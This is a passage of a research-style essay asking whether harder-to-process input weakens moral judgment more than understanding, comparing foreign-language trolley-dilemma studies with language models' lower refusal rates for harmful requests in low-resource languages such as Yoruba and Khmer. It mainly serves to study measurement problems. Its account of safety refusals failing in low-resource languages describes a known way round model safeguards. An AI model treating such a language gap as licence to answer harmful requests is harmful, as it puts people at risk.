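# Does harder-to-process input weaken moral judgment more than understanding? Evidence from humans and language models

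## The question and what would answer it

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked students whether they would kill one man to save five. Of those who read the question in their native language, 18% said yes, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent harmful requests in 23 languages to three language models. The models refused 87.9% of requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English, and 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Yoruba and Khmer.

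Both results are consistent with moral judgment weakening before understanding when a text becomes harder to take in, but neither pair of percentages compares the two. The student may still follow the story and the model may still follow the request, while whatever would normally hold them back has weakened. Their understanding may also have fallen, perhaps by just as much. Processing difficulty means how much harder one version of a text is to take in than another with the same meaning. A foreign language is only one source of it, and others include the print, the wording or another task that occupies the reader.

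### Trolley cases and the dual-process account

Most of the human evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would send it onto another track, where it would kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both dilemmas weigh five lives against one, yet most people would pull the lever and most would not push the man. Psychologists call a choice utilitarian if it accepts the harm for the sake of the better total outcome, and deontological if it rejects the harm despite that outcome. The first name comes from the moral theory that judges an act by its consequences, and the second from the theory that judges it by its conformity to duty.

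The best-known explanation of why people treat the two cases differently is the dual-process account, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues developed from 2001 onwards. It holds that the thought of pushing someone to his death causes a quick, emotional aversion to doing harm, while people weigh the outcomes through a slower, more effortful process. On this account, pulling a lever causes little aversion, so people decide by weighing the outcomes, but on the footbridge the aversion is strong and usually prevails. Several later experiments count against the claim about speed, because they found that people make utilitarian choices no more slowly than deontological ones. The split between feeling and calculation has better support, some of it from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, who accept the push far more often than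 other people do.

The account leads to two opposite predictions for a reader struggling with a foreign language, and Costa and colleagues set out both. Reading a foreign language takes up mental effort needed for weighing outcomes, which should make utilitarian choices rarer. Foreign words also stir less feeling than native ones, which should make utilitarian choices more common. Costa and colleagues expected the weaker feeling to have the larger effect, and they reported a rise in utilitarian choices that psychologists now call the moral foreign-language effect. The rise gives the account only modest support, because a fall would have fit the account just as well.

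It is also hard to infer the thinking behind a choice from the choice itself. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates this with psychopathy. People who score high on psychopathy make more utilitarian choices than people who score low, probably because they care less about causing harm rather than because they care more about the general welfare. A standard trolley question cannot separate these explanations, because accepting one option means rejecting the other. It also confounds moral views with a general preference for action, since the utilitarian option nearly always requires acting and the deontological option requires doing nothing.

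Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that a researcher can infer the reasoning from the answer only by assuming that people use only the two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to its own answer, and that nobody makes a mistake along the way. If a sample splits evenly between pulling the lever and leaving it alone, half may have reasoned about outcomes and half about duties, or everyone may have answered at random. People could answer at random when the text is hard to read, so it is safest to use "utilitarian" and "deontological" only as labels for answers.

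### How models learn to refuse

Language models learn restraint differently. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This gives the model most of its command of languages and its general knowledge, but does not by itself teach it to decline requests. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate example answers, then show it pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards success on set tasks. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. For instance, developers can show the model a harmful request with two answers, a refusal as the better one and a compliant reply as the worse.

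The proportions can be seen in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the post-training at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Only part of the post-training data concerns safety. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) breaks down one Olmo 3 preference dataset of roughly 260,000 pairs, listing 26,706 safety pairs and, in a separate category, only 6,500 multilingual pairs.

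Safety training also covers a narrow range of languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), concludes that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages.

There is therefore a clear reason to expect refusals to fail before understanding does in a low-resource language, one with little text for training models. A model may have seen a fair amount of Swahili in pretraining but almost no examples of refusing in Swahili. Pretraining text in such languages is also scarce, though, so understanding should suffer too, and how models are trained does not by itself settle which suffers more. This explanation does not involve foreign words failing to stir emotion, so even if people and models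 showed the same pattern, they could easily do so for different reasons.

### Four things a test can measure

A person reading the footbridge case has to understand who is standing where and what a push would do, and recognise that something in it is wrong, because the push would be a killing. The person then has to judge what to do and, outside the laboratory, act on that judgment. A model that receives a request in Khmer for help with a burglary can fail at the same four points. It may misread the request, read it correctly but miss the harm, or recognise the harm but not treat it as a reason to refuse. It may also rate the request as one to refuse when asked for a rating, but answer it when given the request alone.

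Trolley questionnaires measure moral judgment, not action, so psychologists have had to study the step from one to the other separately, as in *Virtual Morality*. Refusal tests record what a model did but do not show where a failure began. As Aziz and colleagues point out, a model that does not recognise a harmful request behaves the same way as one that recognises it but does not act on that recognition, so they examined the models' internal activity to tell the two apart.

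A model can appear safe because it failed to understand a harmful request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models with access to software tools responded to harmful requests when they did not call a tool. Only 2.0% of those responses were harmful, but among the smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outright refusals made up just 65.5% of such responses in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. Much of the remainder came from models that could not understand the request or could not answer in the language. The scoring rules of *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, address this problem by giving a low safety score to any reply that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off-topic.

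A model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines, therefore needs to be paired with a measure of task competence, meaning how well the model understands and carries out ordinary requests. Competence has to be measured by accuracy or quality rather than by willingness to answer, because a model can answer a question it has misunderstood.

The human and machine tests also differ in whether a right answer exists. Costa and colleagues told the students in their larger experiment that there was no incorrect answer, so whether the move from 18% to 44% is a change for the worse is a question for moral philosophy. Someone who thinks that five lives outweigh one may well prefer the answers people give in a foreign language. The inconsistency does look like a fault. If the language alone changes the answer, some people would decide the same case in two ways depending on an irrelevant detail,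 and at least one of their answers would be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

In a refusal test, researchers label each request harmful or harmless before the model receives it. Answering a harmful request counts as an error, and so does refusing a harmless one. Researchers have to report wrongful refusals separately, because a model that refused everything would otherwise earn a perfect score. So it is fair to call a model "weakened" if it refuses fewer harmful requests while still answering the harmless ones. Using the word for people requires an argument, such as evidence that their choices have become more erratic or less responsive to the facts of the case.

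### Why raw percentages mislead

If moral judgment drops by 33 percentage points in a study and understanding drops by 14, we cannot conclude from this alone that judgment suffered more. Percentage scores are limited to the range from 0 to 100, and the same loss of underlying ability changes a score by different amounts depending on where it starts.

The logistic scale converts a proportion *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, 95% is about 2.9 and 80% is about 1.4. Subtracting 1.5 from each and converting back gives about 81% and 47%, so the same loss on the logistic scale is a drop of about 14 percentage points from 95% but 33 from 80%. The same subtraction from other starting points gives the following results.

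| Score before | Score after losing 1.5 units | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 3 |
| 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 80% | 47% | 33 |
| 50% | 18% | 32 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 |

Comparing percentages can hide a difference or create a spurious one. If refusals fall from 95% to 62% and comprehension falls from 80% to 47%, both fall by 33 points, but on the logistic scale refusals fall by about 2.5 units and comprehension by 1.5.

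Psychologists have known about the problem for decades and have often ignored it. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) revived Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 warning that when one score falls further than another, a change of scale can often make the difference disappear. In an example they borrow from Loftus, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes over 100 kilometres, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Whether the increases count as equal depends on whether one cares about speed or time. A driver can convert speed to time, but researchers who study memory or judgment rarely know the formula that links a score to the ability behind it.

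Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall the same problem in research on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than other people on almost every task, and researchers repeatedly reported that some particular ability was especially impaired. Many of those findings were artefacts, because a general deficit shows up most strongly on reliable tests made of moderately difficult items. Whichever ability had such a test therefore appeared most impaired. The middle rows of the table show why. A study of language models could repeat the mistake by comparing an easy comprehension quiz with a moderately hard set of safety prompts.

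The logistic scale is also only one of several defensible choices. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan describe an invented company whose mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff in relative terms (a 76% reduction against 30%) and on the logistic scale. All three descriptions are correct. Rohrer and Arslan advise researchers to state which scale they are assuming and why, and to show the result on several scales when more than one is defensible. A finding that holds on all of them deserves more confidence than one that depends on a particular scale.

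Guessing on multiple-choice tests can hide how much understanding a model has lost. With four options, someone who understands nothing scores about 25%. A model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40%, so if it loses everything it knew, its score drops by only 15 points. Once it reaches 25%, an even harder language cannot lower the score, but refusals can keep falling, and the gap between them will look like a special weakness in safety. Aziz and colleagues report accuracies near this floor, about 23% to 35%, for their three models on a standard knowledge test in four low-resource languages.

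When human readers guess, the share of yes answers to a yes-or-no question moves towards 50%. If 18% of readers would push the man when they understand the case, and 30% of those reading a harder version guess at random instead, the rate rises to about 28% even though no one's moral views have changed.

### A fair test

The claim of selective weakening is that harder-to-process input reduces moral judgment or safety behaviour more than it reduces understanding, when both are measured on a comparable scale. Testing this requires measuring both on the same material. If the moral question is about a paragraph in Yoruba, the comprehension question should be about that paragraph too, because general knowledge questions in Yoruba may be much harder or much easier than the request the model has to refuse. Researchers can also apply Chapman and Chapman's remedy by choosing comprehension and moral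 items that people or models answer equally well, and equally consistently, in the easy version. Equal losses in the harder version are then more likely to appear as equal drops in score.

The test also needs several levels of difficulty. With only an easy version and a hard version, almost any pair of drops could be explained by a single loss of comprehension that lowers the two scores at different rates. With more levels, researchers can use state-trace analysis, which plots one score against the other with a point for each condition. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single factor drives both scores, the points must fall along one line. The line may bend, but the two scores must rise and fall together. Suppose a model understands Swahili better than Khmer but refuses harmful requests less often in Swahili. If the difference is too large to be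 noise, those two points break the pattern, and stretching either scale cannot restore it, because stretching a scale never changes the order of the scores on it. Such a reversal would show that something besides general comprehension affects refusals, but not that difficulty was responsible, since the model may have had more safety training in Khmer.

A simpler pattern, in which judgment changes but comprehension does not, is weaker evidence than it looks. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that an effect on one task but not another is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that two abilities are separate. Comprehension scores may stay the same because the test was too easy to detect a loss. In experiments on people, the comprehension questions therefore have to be hard enough that some readers get them wrong even in their own language.

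## The footbridge dilemma in a foreign language, and attempts to repeat the result

Costa and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, which was smaller but better controlled, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the footbridge dilemma next to a cartoon of the scene. On average, they had begun learning the foreign language at 14 and rated their reading of it at 3.1 out of 5. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the native or the foreign language and used that language throughout, even for the consent form. In the native language, 20% chose to push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language.

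| Native language | Foreign language | People | Would push, native | Would push, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Spanish or English | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |

The rate rose in all four groups. The jump in the Hebrew group is weak evidence because it comes from only 18 people. Without them, the rates are 21% and 31%, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance.

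The better-known figures, 18% and 44%, come from the second experiment, which involved 397 native speakers of Spanish and 328 of English, all students (725 in total). Each student read both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, this time without pictures. Language made almost no difference on the switch dilemma, where 81% would pull the lever in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

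Because each language was native to one group and foreign to the other, the researchers could also check whether a moral culture specific to Spanish or English affected the answers. They found that the answers depended on whether the language was foreign, not on which language it was. Among native English speakers, 18% would push the man in English and 40% in Spanish. Among native Spanish speakers, 19% would push him in Spanish and 47% in English.

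However, the experiment had a design weakness: whole classes of 10 to 50 students did the task in the same language. Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, so 725 students in classes provide less information than 725 people assigned individually. The footbridge difference is large enough that chance would remain a very unlikely explanation even if the effective sample were half the size. But the classes came from subjects as different as criminology, neuroscience and architecture, so the two language groups may have differed before the task began.

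### Did the readers understand the dilemma?

The simplest way for poor understanding to raise the footbridge rate is through guessing, which pulls any rate towards 50%. If a share *r* of the foreign-language readers guess and the rest answer as they would in their own language, the footbridge rate is 0.18 × (1 − *r*) + 0.50 × *r*. This equals 0.44 when *r* is about 0.81. If the same share guessed on the switch dilemma, the rate there would fall from 81% to about 56%. The actual foreign-language rate was 80%, so guessing cannot be the main explanation.

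Some students may still have guessed. With about 360 students in each language, sampling error could hide a true fall of up to about 7 points on the switch dilemma, which is what we would expect if 22% of them guessed. That much guessing would raise the footbridge rate by about 7 points, leaving 19 of the 26 points unexplained.

Readers can also misunderstand a story without guessing. Some students may have understood that one man would die and five would live, but missed that they would have to shove him off the bridge themselves. They would in effect be answering the switch dilemma, to which 81% say yes. If 41% of the foreign-language readers made this mistake, the footbridge rate would rise from 18% to 44% and the switch rate would not change. It is hard to believe that so many students missed the central event of a short story. But a smaller share could account for part of the rise, and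 comparing the two dilemmas would not reveal it. The rise was 13 points in the experiment with a cartoon and 26 in the one without, which may be relevant, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

Questions about the story would reveal such misreadings, but Costa and colleagues' checks were limited. In the first experiment they excluded 41 people for failing to understand the scenario, and they describe a comprehension check only in the foreign-language packet. If all 41 came from the foreign-language group, about a fifth of its readers failed the check. So understanding did suffer, and the 33% figure covers only the people who passed. The exclusions also make the comparison not fully random, since they removed poor readers from one group but possibly not from the other.

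In the second experiment the students rated their own understanding, and the researchers excluded anyone who put it below 50%. Among the remaining foreign-language readers, native Spanish speakers rated their understanding at 87% on average and native English speakers at 85%. These students felt they had followed the story, but readers who miss a detail usually don't know they missed it.

Costa and colleagues relied more on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which 455 of the students also took. It consists of three short reasoning puzzles, each with an answer that comes quickly to mind but is wrong. Of those working in the foreign language, 60% solved at least one puzzle, compared with 47% of those working in their native language. This is good evidence that the foreign-language group could read short texts in that language, but not that they understood every detail of the footbridge story.

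The size of their lead is also odd, because two earlier studies cited in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found no difference between native and foreign languages on this test. One possible reason is that the classes working in the foreign language happened to contain stronger reasoners, which is the risk of assigning languages by class.

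Costa and colleagues also concede that the switch dilemma may have had a ceiling effect, because 81% of students already said yes in their native language. But a shift like the one in the footbridge dilemma would probably still have shown up. The footbridge rise from 18% to 44% is about 1.3 units on the logistic scale, and adding 1.3 units to 81% gives about 94%. A 13-point rise would have been easy to see in a sample of this size. A ceiling could explain the lack of a shift only if most of the remaining 19% would refuse to pull the lever in any language.

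The experiments provide good evidence against random answering but weaker evidence against misreading. They don't show whether the result would hold with individual assignment, proper comprehension questions and a wider range of dilemmas.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, made all three changes. They also preregistered both studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Their participants were native German speakers who read the dilemmas in either German or English. Afterwards, both groups saw the dilemmas again and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as what pushing the stranger would do to him and the five workmen.

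In the first study, 64 people judged eight dilemmas in four versions each. In the standard footbridge dilemma, 17% approved of the push in German and 4% in English, the opposite of what Costa and colleagues found. The difference was six people against one and was not significant. Across all eight standard dilemmas, utilitarian choices were slightly less common in English, but this difference was not significant either. Comprehension was also about the same, averaging 13.7 correct answers out of 16 in German and 13.1 in English. The German group scored 89.8 on a vocabulary test and the English group 72.5, so the participants were not equally good at both languages.

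Judging 32 dilemmas in a row may dull people's reactions, so in the second study each person judged only four. This study ran online with 505 people, of whom 124 saw the standard versions. On the footbridge dilemma, 19% approved of the push in German and 24% in English. The margin of error around this 5-point rise runs from roughly −10 to +20 points, so the result fits a true effect of 13 points but is hard to reconcile with one of 26. Approval rose significantly only in a dilemma about torturing a suspected kidnapper, from 54% to 72%. That rise could easily be a fluke, since it was one of four tests and had a p-value of .049. Comprehension scores were almost identical, at 12.9 in German and 13.1 in English.

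Hu and colleagues ran their experiments as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before they collected the data. They recruited Americans who had grown up speaking only English and later became fluent in Spanish. Participants gave a quick answer to each dilemma and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. They then reread the dilemma, took as long as they liked to give a final answer, and rated their certainty again.

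In the first study, 150 people answered 24 dilemmas. Half were personal dilemmas, in which the reader would have to harm someone by direct physical force, as on the footbridge. The others were impersonal, like the switch dilemma. Reading in Spanish made the task harder. People spent an average of 16.6 seconds reconsidering their answer in Spanish, compared with 9.0 seconds in English. In Spanish, their initial certainty was about 0.4 points lower, their final certainty was 5.28 compared with 5.66 in English, and their odds of reversing a decision were more than twice as high.

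Hu and colleagues found no detectable effect of language on participants' choices. Their odds ratio, the odds of a utilitarian choice in the foreign language divided by the odds in the native one, was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.38. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Costa and colleagues' footbridge results give odds ratios of about 2.0 in their first experiment and 3.6 in their second. Hu and colleagues also found no sign of a larger effect in the personal dilemmas.

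The second study, with 121 people and 20 impersonal dilemmas, used process dissociation to estimate concern about causing harm and concern about outcomes separately. Neither differed significantly between the languages. As in the first study, people took longer in Spanish, 32 seconds against 20 for a first decision. Their certainty had also fallen in the first study, but here it was only slightly lower in Spanish and the difference was not significant.

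How Hu and colleagues selected participants limits what their results can show. People could continue only if they correctly answered a comprehension question in their assigned language, which probably removed weaker readers of Spanish. In the first study, 91 people finished in English and only 59 in Spanish. In the second, people reading in Spanish rated their Spanish higher than people reading in English rated theirs. An effect that depends on readers struggling would be hard to find among people who had answered the question correctly.

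Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, tested 255 Chinese students who spoke English as a second language. They chose 14 dilemmas that other people had rated as distressing and difficult to decide. Students made the utilitarian choice 55.3% of the time in Chinese and 57.1% in English, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were much more willing to sacrifice a victim described as badly injured or ill, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the lack of a language effect. However, most people reject the utilitarian choice in the footbridge dilemma, while these students made it more than half the time in both languages. Hou and colleagues also removed people with unusually high or low rates of utilitarian choice, which may have hidden part of any difference.

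The results from Sweden and Britain are mixed. In *Does linguistic similarity matter in the foreign language effect in decision making*, Dylman and Samuel (2026) first gave 104 people in Britain a dilemma about pulling a lever. Native and non-native speakers of English were about equally willing to pull it, and both groups reported almost perfect understanding. The non-native speakers had started learning English at an average age of 7 to 9 and spoke it very well.

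In Dylman and Samuel's second experiment, 145 people in Sweden read the footbridge dilemma in Swedish, and 14.3% of native speakers would push the man, compared with 29.4% of non-native speakers. This is close to the first result of Costa and colleagues, but Dylman and Samuel did not randomly assign people to read in a native or foreign language. The native speakers were students recruited at a university lecture, while the non-native speakers were immigrants recruited through social media groups who had started learning Swedish at around 30. The groups also differed in age, background and experience, any of which could affect willingness to push.

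| Study | People | Dilemma | Utilitarian choices, native | Utilitarian choices, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, experiment 1 | 317 | Footbridge | 20% | 33% |
| Costa and colleagues, experiment 2 | 725 | Footbridge | 18% | 44% |
| Costa and colleagues, experiment 2 | 725 | Switch | 81% | 80% |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, study 1 | 64 | Footbridge | 17% | 4% |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, study 2 | 124 | Footbridge | 19% | 24% |
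| Hou and colleagues | 255 | 14 dilemmas | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| Dylman and Samuel, experiment 2 | 145 | Footbridge | 14.3% | 29.4% |

Hu and colleagues list six other publications that reported no effect, three with mixed results and four in which the effect was reversed. Some of these used many dilemmas, and the average effect over a large set can be close to zero even if the footbridge result is real. For example, Nadarevic and colleagues note that a study of Chinese–English bilinguals by Chan and colleagues found no overall effect across 39 dilemmas but did find one for the footbridge.

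### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving larger studies more weight. Researchers often express the estimate in standard deviations, as *d* or the nearly identical *g*, and by convention call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In an early calculation from 2015, cited by Nadarevic and colleagues, Geipel and colleagues put the effect at 0.52 for the footbridge dilemma and a non-significant 0.11 for the switch dilemma.

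Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, had far more data. They estimated an effect of 0.32 for personal dilemmas, from 50 results, and a significantly smaller effect of 0.11 for impersonal ones, from 33. On the same scale, the footbridge results of Costa and colleagues are 0.30 for the first experiment, a 13-point rise, and 0.59 for the second, a 26-point rise. The average effect for personal dilemmas is therefore about the same as the first result and roughly half the second. For impersonal dilemmas with a yes-or-no question, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

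The individual results behind these averages vary widely. Of the 50 for personal dilemmas, 39 are positive, 10 are negative and one is zero. Nine of the 50 come from a series of experiments by Corey and colleagues, a group that included Costa, and even these range from −0.12 to 0.64. The list also includes the second experiment of Costa and colleagues three times, once for all 725 students and once for each of the two native-language groups. Counting the same students twice gives a large effect too much weight, though with 50 results, removing the duplicates would change the average only slightly.

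Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also found an effect in personal dilemmas. Hu and colleagues used an odds ratio of 1.64 from that work to plan their own sample. If 20% of people would push the man when the dilemma is in their native language, that ratio implies about 29% would when it is in a foreign one. The confidence interval in Hu and colleagues' first study excludes an effect of that size, at least for highly proficient readers and the dilemmas used in that study.

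Nadarevic and colleagues report that Circi and colleagues (2021) found an overall effect of 0.22 across 38 studies. A broader meta-analysis covered 91 experiments with 13,886 participants, with about four fifths of the experiments on moral dilemmas and the rest on decisions about risk. Its pooled odds ratio was 1.34, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 25%. It found no significant difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, so the contrast that Zhu and colleagues report is open to question.

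That broader analysis also estimated that the true odds ratio should lie between 0.29 and 6.11 in 95% of similar future studies, a range that includes large effects in both directions. If the true effects are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, about 65% of such studies would have a true effect in the expected direction and 35% in the opposite direction. The average odds ratio of 1.34 is therefore a poor predictor of the effect for a particular dilemma and group of readers.

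All of these averages will be too high if researchers tend to publish positive results and leave null results unpublished. Hu and colleagues suspect such a publication bias. Egger's test, a common check, measures whether small, imprecise studies tend to report larger effects than precise ones. It found no significant sign of bias in the 91 experiments, but the least precise studies did report large effects, and similarly imprecise studies with null or opposite results were missing. When true effects vary this much, that pattern can arise without bias, and the test is also less reliable. The analysis covered only published articles, so it could not compare them with unpublished ones.

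Zhu and colleagues included three master's theses from Chinese universities, a kind of work that often goes unpublished. Two of the theses contain the largest effects for personal dilemmas in the collection, 1.18 and 1.13, so such work does not always produce null results. Each of these effects came from an experiment with 70 people or fewer, however, and small studies produce extreme results in both directions. One of the two theses also reports two other experiments with effects close to zero. Three theses are too few to show how many null results were never published.

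The preregistered studies are a better check, because the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the results. Neither Nadarevic and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found a general rise in utilitarian choices. Their samples are too small to rule out a modest effect on the footbridge dilemma, but their results are good reason to think that the pooled estimates are somewhat too high.

### Proficiency and similar languages

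If difficulty causes the effect, the effect should shrink as people get better at the foreign language. Costa and colleagues found some support for this when they divided their foreign-language readers by self-rated proficiency. The rise on the footbridge dilemma was 32 points for those below average and 20 points for those above. They had not planned this comparison.

A rise of 32 points puts the less proficient readers at about 50%, which is also the rate that pure guessing would produce. Again, the switch dilemma makes guessing an unlikely explanation. If the two groups were about equal in size and the less proficient readers had guessed on the switch dilemma too, more than 100% of the other group would have had to pull the lever to reach the overall figure of 80%.

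Stankovic and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies, in which people who rated their reading of the foreign language higher were less likely to make the utilitarian choice in it. They suggest that the cause is emotional attachment to the language, not comprehension. But self-rated reading ability is a rough measure of comprehension, and people who read a language well have often used it in daily life and formed attachments in it, so the correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

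Neither Circi and colleagues nor the broader meta-analysis found that proficiency made a difference. This is weak evidence against an effect of proficiency, because most of the underlying studies used self-ratings, the scales differed, and a meta-analysis that uses one average per study loses the differences between individuals. Hu and colleagues compared individuals and found no relation between proficiency and choices in their first study. In their second, people whose Spanish lagged further behind their English showed less concern about causing harm.

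Two other findings bear more directly on difficulty. In experiments by Brouwer, Dutch speakers with very good English showed the effect when they listened to the dilemmas but not when they read them. This fits an explanation based on difficulty, because people usually understand a foreign language less well by ear, as Nadarevic and colleagues point out. A finding by Miozzo and colleagues does not fit that explanation. According to Hu and colleagues, people who had learned both Italian and a regional language such as Venetian in infancy, and spoke them about equally well, made more utilitarian choices in the regional language, although their emotional responses were equally strong in both. Neither language should have been hard for them, so where and when people use a language may change their answers without making the text harder to process.

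The effect could also depend on how similar the two languages are. According to Nadarevic and colleagues, Circi and colleagues found an effect of 0.30 for dissimilar languages and only 0.06 for similar ones, which would explain the null results with German and English. Zhu and colleagues found no such difference between same-family and different-family languages, and Dylman and Samuel report that Stankovic and colleagues found none either. Part of the disagreement comes from how the languages are classified. Circi and colleagues count English and Spanish as dissimilar, but Zhu and colleagues count them as members of the same family, so the experiment with 725 students is in the dissimilar group in one comparison and the same-family group in the other.

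Direct tests have not settled whether the effect depends on how similar the two languages are. In an earlier study, Dylman and Champoux-Larsson found that Swedish speakers showed the effect in French but not in English or Norwegian, which are closer to Swedish. But the participants also rated their understanding of French lower, as Nadarevic and colleagues note, so proficiency could explain the result equally well. When Dylman and Samuel compared speakers of languages close to Swedish with speakers of more distant ones, they found no significant difference on the footbridge dilemma, though the group with more distant languages had only 21 people. Similarity also cannot explain why Hou and colleagues found no effect with Chinese and English, which are very different.

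### How large an effect is credible

For the footbridge and similar personal dilemmas, the best estimate is probably a rise of 5 to 10 percentage points from a starting rate of about 20%. The pooled odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.64 imply rises of about 5 and 9 points. The average that Zhu and colleagues report for personal dilemmas implies a rise of about 13 points, but publication bias may have inflated that average. There may be no effect, particularly among highly proficient readers, and a rise of 26 points is much more than researchers should expect in a new study. For the switch dilemma and other impersonal dilemmas, any effect is probably no more than a few points. For large mixed sets of dilemmas, recent studies suggest an effect close to zero.

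A real rise of 5 to 10 points in the share of readers who choose to push would not by itself show that judgment weakens more than understanding. Costa and colleagues found the largest shift in choices in the experiment where they relied on readers' own ratings of their understanding. Nadarevic and colleagues, who asked detailed comprehension questions in both languages, found no reliable change in comprehension or footbridge choices. Misreading could account for much of a 5-point rise. If 8% of foreign-language readers missed that the dilemma involves pushing someone and answered as if it were the switch dilemma, the share choosing to push would rise from 18% to 23%, and so few mistakes could easily go unnoticed in an average comprehension score.

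## Separating concern for rules, concern for outcomes and comprehension

Even if people do say yes more often in a foreign language, researchers cannot tell from a yes-or-no answer whether they care less about killing the man or more about saving the five. Research on psychopathy has the same ambiguity. Both concerns may also weaken together. If they weaken about equally, readers may give the same answer as they would in their native language, and a study that counts only yes answers will find no effect of language. To tell these cases apart, researchers need some dilemmas in which both concerns favor the same answer.

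### Process dissociation

Process dissociation uses two versions of each dilemma. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) reprints a pair that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski wrote for the method in 2013. A police officer has caught a bomber who won't reveal where his remaining devices are, and must decide whether to beat him and hold his head under water. In the incongruent version, the devices injure people outside cafes, so concern about causing harm conflicts with concern about outcomes. In the congruent version, the devices only spray paint, with nobody around, so both concerns count against the torture.

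The method assumes that readers decide by outcomes with probability U, rejecting the harm in the congruent version and accepting it in the incongruent one. Readers who do not decide by outcomes reject the harm in both versions with probability D, and otherwise accept it in both. This gives two equations:

- Rejection rate in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D
- Rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

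U is the congruent rate minus the incongruent rate, and D is the incongruent rate divided by (1 − U). Researchers interpret U as concern about outcomes and D as concern about causing harm, although strictly both describe patterns of answers. The figures below are invented to show what the method can reveal.

| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rejected, congruent | 0.80 | 0.68 |
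| Harm rejected, incongruent | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| U (concern about outcomes) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| D (concern about causing harm) | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarian choices in incongruent dilemmas | 50% | 56% |

Concern for rules and concern for outcomes are both weaker in the foreign language, yet utilitarian choices rise by 6 points. A researcher who used only incongruent dilemmas might have concluded from this rise that these readers cared more about outcomes.

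However, process dissociation does not separate weaker concern from weaker understanding. People who answer at random reject the harm half the time in both versions, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.5. If a fifth of the native-language readers in the example guessed, the congruent rejection rate would drop to 0.74 and the incongruent rate would stay at 0.50. U would then be 0.24, the same as in the foreign-language column, and D would be 0.66. Guessing could therefore produce the whole fall in U and about two fifths of the fall in D, but not the rise in utilitarian choices.

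Misreading also lowers U, because U depends entirely on noticing how the two versions differ. A reader who doesn't know the word for paint may treat both bombers alike, and a reader who doesn't realize that the officer's "techniques" are torture may accept them in both versions. A fall in D alone is therefore much harder to attribute to poor comprehension than a fall in both D and U.

Rejecting the harm in these dilemmas still always means doing nothing, so a high D could partly reflect a dislike of acting. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, addresses this by adding versions in which a moral rule calls for action. In one set, a hospital director can give a volunteer a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but kill her. In the added versions, the director can save her by sending her home for treatment, but this risks spreading the virus. The virus is deadly in half of the versions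 and causes stomach cramps in the other half. The model estimates how far answers follow outcomes (C), how far they follow moral rules (N), and how far people prefer inaction regardless of either (I). Nadarevic and colleagues used dilemmas of this kind, which is why theirs came in four versions.

### Russian speakers reading in English

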